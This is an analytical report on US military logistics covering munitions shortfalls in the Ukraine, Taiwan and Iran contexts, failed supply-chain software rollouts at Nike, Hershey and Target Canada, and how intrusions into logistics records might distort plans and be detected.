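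The services don't have to buy all the munitions they calculate they need. Under the instruction, they must weigh the requirement against expected stocks and affordability. Their decisions take years to affect stockpiles, because munitions arrive two to four years after the contract, according to *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Budgets approved before fiscal 2024 paid for the missiles delivered in 2026.

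### Artillery shells for Ukraine

Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American factories made about 14,000 artillery shells of 155 mm calibre a month, and European factories could make roughly 25,000. In March 2023 Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, told European Union governments that his army was firing about 110,000 a month. At that rate, a month of prewar American output would have lasted less than four days.

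Even 110,000 shells a month was less than Ukraine needed. Reznikov said his army needed at least 356,000 a month and had the guns to fire nearly 600,000. A planner who used 110,000 as the demand of a large land war would repeat the War Department's Second World War mistake of treating the amount fired under rationing as the amount needed.

Production has risen since then, but more slowly than governments promised. The EU pledged in March 2023 to send Ukraine a million shells within a year and delivered about half on time. European officials expected capacity to reach about two million a year by the end of 2025, though output can fall below that if factories lack explosives or orders. The US Army set a goal of 100,000 shells a month, originally for late 2025, but was making about 40,000 a month that year.

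In July 2026, the Army was still short of its goal for 155mm shell production, and the Pentagon's inspector general blamed manufacturing problems (Peck, 2026, *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production*). The Army had spent $469 million on a new plant in Mesquite, Texas, that had made no metal shell parts (CBS News, *Defense watchdog finds new 155mm artillery plant failed to produce parts*). The Army knew in 2022 that the project was risky. It now plans to run two production lines there instead of three and make 20,000 units a month (Breaking Defense).

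CSIS traces the low requirements to the end of the Cold War. The Pentagon stopped planning for a war with the Soviet Union and prepared for two regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, which it expected to be fairly short. This is like moving up the table in the invented example. The number of large defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, and the remaining firms treated spare capacity as waste.

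GAO's *DOD Munitions*, published in November 2026, found that the Pentagon's total requirement had not driven the increase in shell production either. Defense officials told GAO that without an overall plan, the services can end up reacting to world events. GAO warned that the services might buy more of some munitions than they are projected to need. Shells may be among them, since CSIS thinks the ground munitions sent to Ukraine would matter little in a war with China. The Army was right to respond to Ukraine's shortage, but Ukraine's rate of fire is a poor guide to how many shells American forces need.

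### Anti-ship missiles in a war over Taiwan

The best-known public estimate of munitions use in a war with China comes from a CSIS wargame, which Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham described in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). They simulated a 2026 Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Players moved forces on a map, and rules based on past battles and weapons data determined the losses. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

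In *Empty Bins in a Wartime Environment* (2023), Seth Jones of CSIS reported that the American players in the war game typically fired more than 5,000 long-range missiles in three weeks, including 4,000 air-launched JASSMs. In every run, they used up their roughly 450 Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles (LRASMs) within the first week. Aircraft can fire LRASMs from beyond the reach of many Chinese air defences, so once these missiles run out, aircraft must fly closer to hit a ship.

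Most of the invasions failed even though the LRASMs ran out, so using up a missile does not necessarily mean losing the war. It makes sense to fire LRASMs early, while the landing ships are still full of troops. The 24 runs are weaker evidence than 24 separate studies would be, because they shared most of their rules. One important assumption was that the JASSM, designed for targets on land, could also hit ships. Without that assumption, the players would have found the invasion fleet much harder to stop.

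The game also covered only a few weeks of fighting. Players had little reason to save missiles for a second month, so the game may exaggerate how quickly a cautious commander would use them. But the scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in 2021 that the United States was preparing for a short war with China and should expect a long one. If they are right, the number of missiles used in three weeks is far below the requirement.

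The war with Iran has used few anti-ship missiles but many JASSMs. CSIS's *Last Rounds?* estimates that about 1,100 of the extended-range version had been used by the April 2026 ceasefire. CSIS's later analysis estimates that about a third of the JASSM stock was used, which implies that roughly 2,200 were left. At the wargame's average rate, those would last less than 12 days.

### Missiles and interceptors in the Middle East

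During the Twelve-Day War between Israel and Iran in June 2025, US forces fired more than 150 THAAD interceptors and around 80 SM-3s, both of which shoot down ballistic missiles. No new THAAD interceptors had arrived since August 2023, and CSIS expected the next delivery by April 2027.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the 39 days before a ceasefire, and in July they were bombing Iran again. *Here's what's at stake if the U.S. really is low on munitions* (Scribner, 2026) collected the estimates used in the table, most of them from CSIS. The Tomahawk stock is a prewar range reported by the Washington Post, minus the 1,000 or more missiles that US forces have fired.

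| Weapon | Purpose | Used in the 2026 war | Left | Back to prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | Air and missile defence | 1,000–1,400 | Under 840 | Mid-2029 |
| THAAD | Defence against ballistic missiles | About 200 | About 250 | Mid- to late 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Long-range strikes from ships | Over 1,000 | 2,100–3,500 at most | Late 2030 to early 2031 |

These figures are uncertain because the Pentagon keeps the size of its stocks secret. CSIS counts the missiles that budget documents list as delivered, assumes they last 20 years, then subtracts 5 percent for training and testing, along with an estimate of combat use. The Pentagon's own count may also contain errors. GAO found that the department had not regularly reconciled its central munitions database with the services' records.

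How long the Patriot shortage lasts depends partly on allies. The factory makes about 600 a year, and about half go to other countries. At that rate the United States would need four years to replace 1,200 interceptors, or two if it kept them all. Lockheed Martin plans to make 2,000 a year by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*

On 3 September, President Donald Trump called reports of low stocks inaccurate and wrote that the country had "virtually unlimited amounts of Mid to High Grade Ammunition". His claim is close to true for some weapons. CSIS found ample stocks of guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each and carry the same 1,000-pound payload as a $2.6 million JASSM. US forces relied on long-range missiles in the first days of the war and switched to shorter-range weapons as they destroyed Iran's air defences.

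A shortage of long-range missiles may force US units to use weapons with ranges under 300 miles (480 kilometres), according to a November CSIS analysis described in *US missile shortages create a range problem, report shows* (Fletcher, 2026). Commanders can still attack with these weapons, but at greater risk to the pilots. Defence is less flexible because, according to CSIS, there is no good substitute for the Patriot, THAAD and Standard Missile interceptors against ballistic missiles.

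### Ukraine's Patriots and a bombing plan

In early July 2025 the Pentagon held back a shipment to Ukraine that included Patriot interceptors and 155 mm shells, citing low US stocks. The Guardian reported that the United States had only about a quarter of the Patriot interceptors its war plans required. But NBC News reported that senior officers had assessed the shipment and found it would not endanger American readiness. Within about a week, Trump announced that the United States would resume sending weapons.

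Both reports could be correct. The shipment reportedly contained about 30 Patriot missiles, too few to matter much to a stock that was short by thousands. If officials refuse all aid until the stock meets the requirement for every war plan, they will refuse even aid that adds almost no risk. The pause looks like a false limit, although many small shipments could together do real harm.

A year later, low stocks affected a decision on an American operation. In July 2026, after nearly two weeks of nightly strikes on Iran, Trump was considering a much larger bombing campaign. He put it aside after meeting his advisers on 24 July, according to Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage* (2026). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly advised that the campaign was feasible but could dangerously reduce the interceptors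 available in the region. Israel National News' *Trump paused expanded Iran campaign over dwindling missile defense stockpiles* (2026) credits this account to the New York Times.

Trump denied that munitions were the reason. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials claim munitions shortage wouldn't hinder renewed Iran strikes* summarises Wall Street Journal reporting in which officials say that Caine saw the shortage as an added risk but not one that ruled out the operation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander in the region, reportedly thought he could manage with the interceptors he had, because the attack would destroy much of Iran's ability to launch missiles.

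Cooper had some evidence for this view. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war, and its launches had fallen by 90 percent after a week. But those first days would be the most dangerous. If US forces fired two Patriots at each of 500 missiles, they would use 1,000, more than CSIS thinks they had left. That is a worst case, since other interceptors and allied forces would be used against some of the missiles, and Iran might no longer be able to fire so many.

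The same problem arises in planning for a war with China. The Heritage Foundation's *Theater Missile Defense Inventory* argues that strikes on the Chinese mainland are vital to reducing the number of interceptors US forces would need, but that those forces must have enough interceptors to hold out until the strikes take effect.

In his reported advice, Caine separated what was feasible from what risk was acceptable, which left the choice to the president. The interceptor shortage probably influenced the decision, but the advisers also feared a regional war, harm to Gulf allies, and energy and refugee crises. Few if any of them favoured the larger campaign. Nearly everything known about the meeting comes from unnamed officials.

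It is less clear whether Trump had heard about the shortage earlier. General Randy George, then the Army's chief of staff, had warned before the war that missile-defence munitions would be short into 2030, according to CBS News' *Ousted general warned of years-long missile defense shortage before Iran war*. JINSA's *Arsenal of Procrastination* quotes a Washington Post report in which an unnamed official said on 20 July, of the lack of munitions for a wider war, "I don't think the White House is aware of that." About ten days later, Trump demanded to know why he had apparently been misled about the shortages, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Trump, Hegseth clashed at Camp David over Iran missile depletion concerns* (2026). If these accounts are accurate, the estimate existed for months before it reached the person making the decision.

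### Wrong forecasts and unfunded requirements

A munitions stock can run out because the requirement was too low or because it was not fully funded. Suppose a service calculates that it needs 1,000 missiles, buys 700, and then fights a war in which it needs 3,000. Full funding would have reduced the shortfall only from 2,300 to 2,000, because the estimate was 2,000 too low.

The Pentagon has made errors of this kind for a long time. GAO reported in 2001 that auditors had published 20 reports since 1994 on weaknesses in the requirements process, 17 of them from the Pentagon's inspector general. In 2025, the Army raised the total number of PAC-3 MSE interceptors it intended to buy from 3,376 to 13,773. Most of the increase must reflect a new view of the wars the Army might fight and the number of targets it would face, because changes in the missile's performance could not explain a fourfold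 rise.

Budget choices have also contributed. According to CSIS, munitions compete for funding with ships and aircraft, which serve visibly for 30 years, while missiles sit in a bunker and may expire unused. The services have therefore often cut munitions to pay for other things, even when they recognised the need for them. CSIS attributes the low deliveries expected in the next few years to small past orders.

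Money can't quickly fix a munitions shortage once a war has begun. In *The Iran war drained U.S. missile stocks needed to deter China* (John, 2026), Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, says the arsenal depends on weapons that are "exquisite, expensive, and hard to produce". He recommends adding cheaper precision weapons that commercial factories can make. One such weapon already in use, the LUCAS drone, costs $35,000 and flies about 500 miles but carries only a 40-pound warhead. It could replace a Tomahawk against a parked aircraft, but not against a bunker.

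Some of the present shortage resulted from a deliberate choice rather than a forecasting error or a failure to buy. The United States fired the missiles because its leaders judged the war with Iran worth the risk of having fewer for the next war. Commanders are entitled to make that choice if they know how many missiles are left.

Outsiders cannot work out how much each cause contributed, because the public record lacks reliable figures for both requirements and stocks. Congress is better placed, because the U.S. Code requires each service chief to send the defence committees the unconstrained requirement and the expected inventory every year. For each type of missile, the committees' staff could check whether the service had met its own requirement before the war and, if it had, ask which assumption was wrong.

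## Failures of supply-chain planning software

Officials review each stage of the Pentagon's missile requirements, but an armed force also uses so many ordinary items, such as filters and bearings, that nobody could plan them one by one. Planning software forecasts demand for these items, compares it with stock records and places many orders automatically. Retailers and manufacturers use the same kind of software, sometimes from the same suppliers. Listed companies must explain large losses to shareholders, so outsiders can trace what went wrong in unusual detail.

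### How one wrong entry spreads

Suppose an army depot repairs 10 helicopter gearboxes a week. The bill of materials, which lists the parts that go into each item, shows four bearings per gearbox, so the software forecasts a need for 40 bearings a week. New bearings arrive six weeks after the depot orders them, a delay called the lead time. The software orders 400 more whenever the stock falls to the reorder point:

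reorder point = weekly use × lead time in weeks + safety stock

With a safety stock of one week's use, the reorder point is 40 × 6 + 40 = 280 bearings.

Suppose a clerk enters the lead time as two weeks. The reorder point drops to 120 bearings, enough for three weeks, but the next delivery still takes six. For three weeks the depot can't repair any gearboxes, and units send theirs elsewhere. The depot therefore uses 400 bearings in 13 weeks, or about 31 a week. If the software treats this lower usage as lower demand and adopts the average as its new forecast, the reorder point falls to 92 and the next shortage lasts 3.7 weeks.

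A wrong pack size can stop orders. Suppose the lead time is correct, but the record lists 25 bearings to a carton when a carton holds five. The software orders 16 cartons to get 400 bearings, and only 80 arrive. If the storekeeper counts cartons, the record rises by 400 and includes 320 bearings that don't exist. Once the shelf is empty, nobody can draw more bearings, so the record stays at 320. Because that is above the reorder point of 280, the software never orders again. A planner who trusts the record will count on 80 gearbox repairs that the depot can't do.

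### Nike, 2000 to 2001

In June 2000 Nike began using software from i2 Technologies to forecast demand for its shoes and turn the forecasts into factory orders. According to CIO's *Nike Rebounds*, which draws on court documents, the forecasting and ordering programs stored data in different formats and followed different rules. The system ignored some orders and duplicated others. It also deleted order data after six to eight weeks, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make. Asian factories received far too many orders for the Air Garnett, a slow seller, and too few for popular models.

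Many of these details come from shareholders who sued Nike. Judge King dismissed their complaint but let them revise it (*In Re Nike, Inc. Securities Litigation*, 2002). He found they had not shown that senior executives knew how serious the problem was, and he did not rule on whether the software had failed. Nike's chief financial officer, Donald Blair, had already confirmed the main points, telling investors that the software had not performed as expected and that Nike had ordered too many of some shoes and ordered others too late.

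Nike's managers knew of the faults well before the public did, and the company says it had fixed them by November 2000. But making shoes took about nine months, so the bad orders were still leaving Nike with the wrong stock. On 26 February 2001, more than eight months after the software went live, Nike warned that quarterly earnings would be 34 to 38 cents a share instead of 50 to 55.

CIO puts the lost sales at more than $100 million. Nike's annual filing (2001) shows a profit of $97 million for the quarter, down from $145 million a year earlier. Nike had expected a flat quarter, so the $48 million drop is a reasonable measure of the immediate damage. Profit for the full year still rose 1.8 percent.

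While the faults lasted, staff moved forecasts into the ordering program by hand, as often as once a week, and consultants built databases to bypass parts of the software. Nike also paid to fly some shoes to customers, and it expected to be selling off the surplus shoes until late 2001. In spring 2001 it moved short- and medium-range shoe planning to SAP software, which relied more on orders and less on forecasts. CIO reports that planners check the forecasts and trust them less for new products.

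### Hershey, 1999

Hershey had plenty of chocolate in the autumn of 1999 but struggled to deliver it. In July, shortly before the Halloween and Christmas season, the company had switched to a new system for orders, billing and transport, and problems soon followed in customer service, warehousing and shipping. Hershey's *Form 10-Q* (1999) reports $427 million of finished goods in early October, up from $322 million at the end of 1998. Some of that increase was probably normal stocking for the holidays, but anyone who looked only at the stock figure would have thought the company was well prepared. A military planner makes the same mistake by counting shells in a depot as if they had already reached the guns.

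Hershey warned investors on 13 September, about two months after the switch. It expected the year's earnings to be 8 to 10 percent below analysts' forecasts, according to CNNfn's *Hershey outlook turns sour* (1999). In late December, Hershey announced that December sales would also be lower than expected.

Hershey's sales fell by $465 million in 1999, but the company attributes $344 million of that to the sale of its pasta business. The remaining $121 million is the net effect of several changes, including the shipping problems and the launch of new sweets. Excluding the one-off gain from the pasta sale, profit fell by $46 million, or 13 percent.

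Hershey kept the new system and worked through its faults. Because of the shipping problems, the company's American retail sales grew more slowly than the industry's in the first half of 2000, according to its *Proxy Statement and 2000 Annual Report to Stockholders* (2001). Figures published by Just Food show total sales up 6 percent that year, though 1999 had been a bad year.

### Target Canada, 2013 to 2015

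The American retailer Target opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013. For *The Last Days of Target*, Castaldo interviewed close to 30 former employees. Staff had to enter about 75,000 products into SAP software, each with dozens of details such as size, weight and pack quantity. Recent graduates did much of this work, and one former employee said nobody had told them the data had to be right. Some entered inches instead of centimetres, or put length, width and height in the wrong order. An internal team estimated that about 30 percent of the information was accurate, compared with 98 to 99 percent in Target's American system.

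The warehouse software could not process shipments whose pack sizes differed from the record. If 1,000 toothbrushes were listed as ten boxes of 100 but arrived as four boxes of 250, workers set them aside. Buyers had also ordered too much because they made forecasts as if the new stores were established American ones. Warehouses overflowed while store shelves stood empty, and head office often saw missing products listed as in stock.

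Managers discovered the bad data in 2012, before any store opened. That autumn they stopped the buying department's normal work for two weeks so staff could check every entry with suppliers. This removed the worst errors, but many remained. At a meeting in February 2013, two people expressed strong doubts about opening on schedule, though neither called outright for a delay.

Two other problems went unnoticed until 2014. Target judged its analysts by the share of their products that were in stock. Some analysts had switched off automatic reordering for certain items, because the software then stopped reporting those items as out of stock. This raised their in-stock figures without improving supply, much as a commander can improve a readiness figure by delaying the record of a broken truck. Some large suppliers had also mistaken the date goods were due at the warehouse for the date to ship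 them, a lead-time error like the one in the bearing example. Former employees disagree about how much harm this error did.

In 2014 Target stopped letting analysts control the reordering switch for some products and added a check that blocked orders with invalid data. By Christmas the shelves were much fuller, but too few customers came back. Target Canada filed for creditor protection in January 2015 and closed all 133 stores by April. Its parent wrote off $5.4 billion, according to Fortune (2015).

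Bad data was only one cause of Target Canada's failure. Fortune puts store locations first among the causes, and Target had paid $1.8 billion for leases that pushed it to open stores quickly. Accenture, the consultancy that helped install SAP, says its work was successful and unrelated to the problems.

### The Air Force's cancelled system

The US Air Force began the Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) in 2004 to replace more than 200 older logistics systems with one built on commercial software from Oracle. It cancelled the program in November 2012 after spending about $1 billion. One top manager described the resulting capability as "negligible", according to Federal Times' *Report Details Costly, Failed Air Force Logistics Project* (2013). The Air Force estimated that delivering a quarter of the original plan would cost another $1.1 billion and take until 2020.

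The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in 2014 that the Air Force had intended to change its procedures to match those built into the commercial software, but that its organisations had resisted. The program customised the software instead, which added cost and delay. The subcommittee also blamed weak leadership, since the program had six managers in eight years. The Air Force had recognised early on that failing to change its procedures could endanger the program, but it did not deal with the risk.

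An Air Force review team was more positive, concluding that much of the work "can be reused" and that the program was a first step towards understanding the size of the task. That may be true, but the service could have mapped its own systems for far less than $1 billion before choosing software to replace them.

ECSS never came into wide use, so it did not distort many logistics estimates the way Nike's software distorted factory orders. Because it failed, planners had to keep combining data from the old systems.

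### Transportation Command's household moves

US Transportation Command's attempt to have one company manage the shipment of service members' household goods failed in 2025. It had hired HomeSafe Alliance, under a contract worth up to $17.9 billion over nine years, to coordinate moving firms through a single digital system. Problems connecting HomeSafe's software to the government's helped delay the first moves until April 2024.

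The larger problem was a shortage of movers. Many moving firms thought HomeSafe's rates were too low and declined the work, so families waited for crews that came late or not at all. The Pentagon terminated the contract in June 2025. Better software could have shown the shortage sooner, but it could not have made the firms accept the rates. The command was able to return the shipments to its older program because it had moved them to HomeSafe in stages and kept the older program running.

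### Rollouts that worked

These cases are well known because they went badly, so they are not evidence of how often such projects fail. Nike continued with its much larger SAP project after the trouble with i2. In one quarter of 2003, its gross margin rose to 43.0 percent, from 41.4 percent a year earlier, and Blair credited three-quarters of the improvement to a tighter supply chain and cleaner inventories, according to the trade magazine Baseline. The Canadian grocer Loblaws took two years longer than planned to install SAP because of unreliable data, but it stayed in business, unlike Target in Canada. The US Army's GCSS-Army also runs on SAP, and units across the service order parts through it every day despite the bad entries in it.

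Introducing software in stages seems to help, because a company that switches one function at a time has fewer possible causes to check when something breaks. Hershey installed the first part of its new system, covering purchasing, accounts and factory stocks, in January 1999, and traced its troubles to the July start-up. Staging does not guarantee success, however. Target opened three test stores before the rest and went ahead despite the problems they revealed.

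### How far the comparison holds for armed forces

Businesses can be slow to find and fix planning errors even when customers complain. Shoppers in Guelph, Ontario, wrote about Target's empty shelves soon after the store opened, but Target took more than a year to find out that analysts had switched off reordering. Nike needed months to work through its errors.

A peacetime force could take far longer to discover a wrong stock record, because it may rarely use the items it would need most in a war. If units request a part at random, once a year on average, there is a 37 percent chance that nobody will ask for it in a given year. An error in that part's record could last for several years, and planners would meanwhile wrongly treat the part as available.

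Businesses can also switch suppliers more easily than armies can. A shop that can't get one brand of toothpaste can sell another, but an army that needs fuel tanks for the Bradley has to wait for the one firm that makes them.

Armed forces have an advantage over most companies because they keep reserves and can order people to work around the software. F-35 squadron leaders did this when they cleared jets to fly despite bad records in ALIS. Companies can improvise too, but Target's overworked staff could not check every shelf by hand for long.

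Reserves can also make it harder to notice the error that created the need for them. In the example with the wrong lead time, a reserve of 120 bearings would cover the three-week shortage. If the depot refilled it after each delivery, repairs would never stop and nobody would have a reason to check the lead time. If a war then doubled the use of bearings to 80 a week before the software adjusted its forecast, the 120 bearings in regular stock at the reorder point would last only a week and a half. The depot would need another 360 to keep working until the delivery arrived, three times what the reserve holds. A depot can catch the error in peacetime by comparing recorded lead times with actual delivery dates and by investigating whenever it draws on the reserve.

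## Intrusion into military logistics networks

In the bearing example, a clerk's typing error stopped a depot's repairs for three weeks. An intruder who changed the same entry would do the same damage, and the depot would probably assume the clerk had made a mistake.

Intruders can also steal data, such as shipping lists that reveal a plan, or shut down a system that a force needs to move its supplies. The staff will notice a shutdown and can switch to telephones and paper. Theft may go unnoticed for years and can show the enemy which route to attack, but it leaves the records correct. Altered records do the most harm to a logistics estimate because the staff keeps relying on them.

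### Three trucks out of 75

Suppose a transport battalion has 75 heavy trucks, 66 of them working, and a proposed advance needs 64. An intruder changes the status of three working trucks to "awaiting parts". The staff now counts 63, and the plan fails the feasibility test. If each truck has an 88 percent chance of working on a given day, the total often changes by three, so the drop would look normal.

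If an intruder listed working trucks as broken, the error could stay hidden because drivers might never try to start them. Listing broken trucks as working would create false assurance, but the battalion would find out when drivers tried to start them.

This intruder knows that the plan needs 64 trucks and is lucky that the battalion has only two to spare. If 72 trucks were working, the intruder would have to change nine entries, and a mechanic would be more likely to notice. But an intruder who knew nothing about the plan could still distort it by altering a figure that many estimates share, such as a planning factor. F-35 squadrons are especially exposed because ALIS can flag a sound jet over a single missing record. One bad record for each jet could ground a squadron of 12 until its leaders waived the rule.

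### Theft and shutdowns, but no proven alteration

No intruder is publicly known to have changed a military plan by secretly altering a force's logistics records. The best-documented intrusions did other kinds of harm.

| Case | Main harm | Altered logistics records |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation Command contractors, 2012–13 | Theft and continuing access | None reported |
| Maersk, 2017 | Loss of service | None reported; the malware made data unusable |
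| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | Access that could allow later disruption | None reported |
| Russian campaign against aid shipments, since 2022 | Theft | None reported |
| Freezers at US bases, August 2026 | Spoiled food, cause not established | None reported, though settings apparently changed at one base |
| Air Force Cloud One, 2026 | Access, with any theft unknown | Not publicly known |

### Intrusions that Transportation Command did not know about

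The fullest public account is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*, released in 2014. The committee found about 50 successful intrusions and other hostile events aimed at the command's contractors between June 2012 and May 2013. At least 20 were successful intrusions by sophisticated groups, and the committee attributed all of these to China. The FBI or a defense investigative agency knew of nearly all of them, but Transportation Command knew of only two.

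More than 80 companies had contracts that required them to report certain intrusions to the command, but by August 2013 it had received only two reports. The committee then asked 11 contractors what intrusions they had detected in the first half of that year. Eight knew of none, though they may have missed them. The other three listed 32, 11 of them by sophisticated groups, and the command knew of only one of those 11 intrusions.

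The clause covered only networks that held defense data at the time of the intrusion. In a war, the command would also depend on the systems that airlines and shipping companies use for ordinary business, because private airlines provide more than 90 percent of its capacity to move passengers. The agencies that knew about the intrusions often did not realise that the victims worked for the command. The command did not give the FBI a list of its contractors until January 2014, when the inquiry was nearly over.

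The intruders stole flight details and passwords from one airline, and in 2012 they got into several systems aboard a ship under contract to the command. The committee warned that a foreign government could use such access in a crisis. It did not mention any altered shipping records in its conclusions, although the public version omits classified passages. The counts are also old, and Congress has since required contractors that the Pentagon designates as operationally critical to report intrusions, so the command should now hear about more of them.

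### Maersk's ten days

NotPetya was malware that the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military. It spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017 and disabled computers at companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, whose American subsidiary has long carried military cargo. Maersk's booking systems and many of its port terminals stopped working, and employees took bookings through personal email accounts and WhatsApp.

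Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the following January that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, and that its shipping volume had dropped by only 20 percent during that time. Maersk put the cost at $250 million to $300 million. If a military sealift lost a fifth of its capacity for ten days, it would finish about two days late, a delay that a commander could plan around.

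The recovery also depended on luck. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that the malware had wiped all but one copy of the data that controlled access to Maersk's network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the malware arrived.

### Preparations for a crisis and spying on aid shipments

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that the company first described in May 2023. Its targets included organisations on Guam, where the United States has major air and naval bases. In February 2024, American and allied agencies warned that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and in some cases had stayed for at least five years. They inferred that it was preparing to disrupt services during a crisis or war. China denies involvement. Planners should take the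 agencies' inference seriously, because a port without electricity cannot run its cranes, even if the deployment data are accurate.

The NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), issued that May by agencies from 11 countries, describes a Russian military intelligence unit's spying campaign against aid to Ukraine. The unit had targeted dozens of organisations in 13 countries since 2022, including ports, airports and companies that move goods by air, sea and rail. It sought access to accounts with details of aid shipments, including the sender, recipient, route, container numbers and contents.

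The unit also tried to get into internet-connected cameras. Of a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81 percent were in Ukraine and most of the others were in neighbouring countries. The agencies think the unit probably used cameras near border crossings and railway stations to follow shipments. An enemy with both the shipping list and a view of the railway can check one against the other, which many logistics staffs cannot do with their own data.

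### Incidents in 2026

Hackers got into Cloud One, an Air Force computing platform that supports logistics and carries maintenance records, in early 2026, according to an unnamed person cited in ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). The person called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any mission-critical or classified systems. Sanders (2026) reports in *US Air Force system hacked* that the Air Force discovered the breach during an upgrade in the month before 27 November. If both accounts are right, the breach went unnoticed for most of a year.

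At the time of the Senate inquiry, Transportation Command's head estimated that more than 90 percent of deployment and distribution transactions ran on unclassified systems, so the assurance about classified systems is of limited comfort to logisticians. Neither news report indicates whether the hackers changed any maintenance records.

In late August, freezers failed at at least six grocery stores on US military bases. Those at Fort Huachuca in Arizona switched to defrost overnight and heated the food inside. At the end of October, officials had not publicly established a cause or named a culprit, according to *Pentagon Cyber Command Freezer Probe Explained* (Parry, 2026). A week later, US agencies warned that hackers were targeting temperature controls worldwide. *US agencies warn of refrigeration hacks amid suspected attacks on military bases* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials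 suspected hackers linked to Iran of causing the failures at the bases.

These shops do not feed an army in the field, but the episode shows how a stock record can become false without anyone changing it. A store's inventory record could have been correct at midnight and still have listed spoiled food as available the next morning.

US agencies also worry about hidden changes to industrial equipment. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) concerns the small computers that run machinery such as pumps. In July the agencies added guidance on detecting malicious changes to reusable blocks of the controllers' code. Such changes may affect supply by altering what a machine does, but they do not alter logistics records.

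### Why the lack of a known case proves little

When soldiers' entries are as unreliable as those for the Army's bulldozers, an altered record looks like an ordinary mistake, and an investigator who finds it has little reason to suspect an intruder. Transportation Command did not know about most intrusions at its contractors, which shows that a victim may also not know to look for an intruder.

Intruders have used false data to deceive people outside military logistics. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. In 2011 an attack on Iran's state shipping line reportedly corrupted its cargo records, and staff lost track of containers and sent some to the wrong places. The shipping attack is the closest known case to falsifying military logistics data, but the victim was a commercial fleet and the damage was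 soon obvious.

There are also good reasons to think quiet alteration is rare. Stolen data is useful immediately, whereas a changed record may affect no decision, and a mechanic may correct it the next day. Making the change also risks exposing access that took years to gain. An intruder might therefore wait for a war to alter records, so the absence of known cases in peacetime is a poor guide to what would happen in wartime.

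General Randall Reed, who heads Transportation Command, warned in September 2026 that adversaries could use AI to manipulate algorithms and lead logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence" (Lawrence, 2026, *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries*). The article gives no example of this having happened.

### F-35 cyber tests

The Pentagon tests some of its systems by having its own specialists look for weaknesses. It planned nine such tests for the F-35 in fiscal 2025 and held three. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, attributes the delays mainly to the loss of people from the test team and partly to the program office's funding priorities. The program office planned to hold the other six tests in fiscal 2026.

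The tests that took place found more deficiencies, though DOT&E also credits the program with fixing many earlier ones. The public report does not describe the new deficiencies, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them would let an intruder change a maintenance record. Testers have also had to use permanently grounded jets that the program needs for software development, and they have limited their tests to avoid harming that work. A retired test aircraft was due to become available for cyber tests in late 2025.

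DOT&E wants deeper testing of the aircraft, ALIS and ODIN. It also wants the program to fix known flaws in ALIS and check the fixes there before moving to ODIN. This order makes sense because any flaw left in the old code would move with it, and testers would then have to work out whether the code or its new environment caused a fault. However, squadrons would have to wait longer for ODIN.

Another recommendation is to simulate the effects of an intrusion during mission rehearsals. For logistics, a rehearsal could include a few false parts records to see whether the squadron notices them and how many jets it can still launch.

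### Counting the items that decide the plan

The simplest defence is to inspect equipment in person, but a random check can easily miss a few altered records. If the transport battalion inspected 15 of its 75 trucks at random, it would have a 49 percent chance of including at least one of the three with a false status.

The battalion would do better to inspect the 12 trucks that its records list as broken, because they caused the plan to fail. Inspecting them would reveal all three and, at ten minutes a truck, take one mechanic two hours. When a plan passes narrowly, the staff should instead inspect the trucks listed as working. These checks also catch typing errors and late entries, so they are worth the time even if no intruder has changed the records.

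The inspectors should record their findings before they see the official status, and report them to the planners by a separate route. If they enter them only in the original database, an intruder with access could change the record again.

### Comparing records with stock

A depot can also check that its figures add up. If it starts the month with 1,200 tyres, receives 300 and issues 450, it should have 1,050 left. An intruder who changed that last figure to 850 would create an obvious error, but could hide it from this check by also raising the number issued from 450 to 650.

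The units that drew the tyres would still have receipts for 450, and 1,050 tyres would still be on the shelves. Comparing the depot's records with the units' receipts would expose the change if the two are in separate systems. The depot should also physically count any item whose shortage could stop an operation.

Reed said Transportation Command is building a "secure, authoritative data layer". The layer would be easier to guard than dozens of separate databases. Like Army Vantage, though, it would still need independent checks, in this case against contractors' own records and physical counts.

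### Signed records

A digital signature can show whether anyone has changed a record since its author approved it. A mechanic's device uses a secret key to compute a code from the entry, and other computers use a matching public key to check the code against the entry. If someone later changes "working" to "awaiting parts", the check fails. If each entry also includes a code computed from the previous one, deleting an entry leaves a visible break in the sequence.

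Checking signatures on millions of records is much easier than verifying those records with physical counts. But a signature does not show that an entry was true, because a mechanic can sign a false entry, and so can an intruder who has taken over the mechanic's account. The Army should also sign its planning factors when its logistics staff approves them each year, because one altered factor would distort every estimate that used it.

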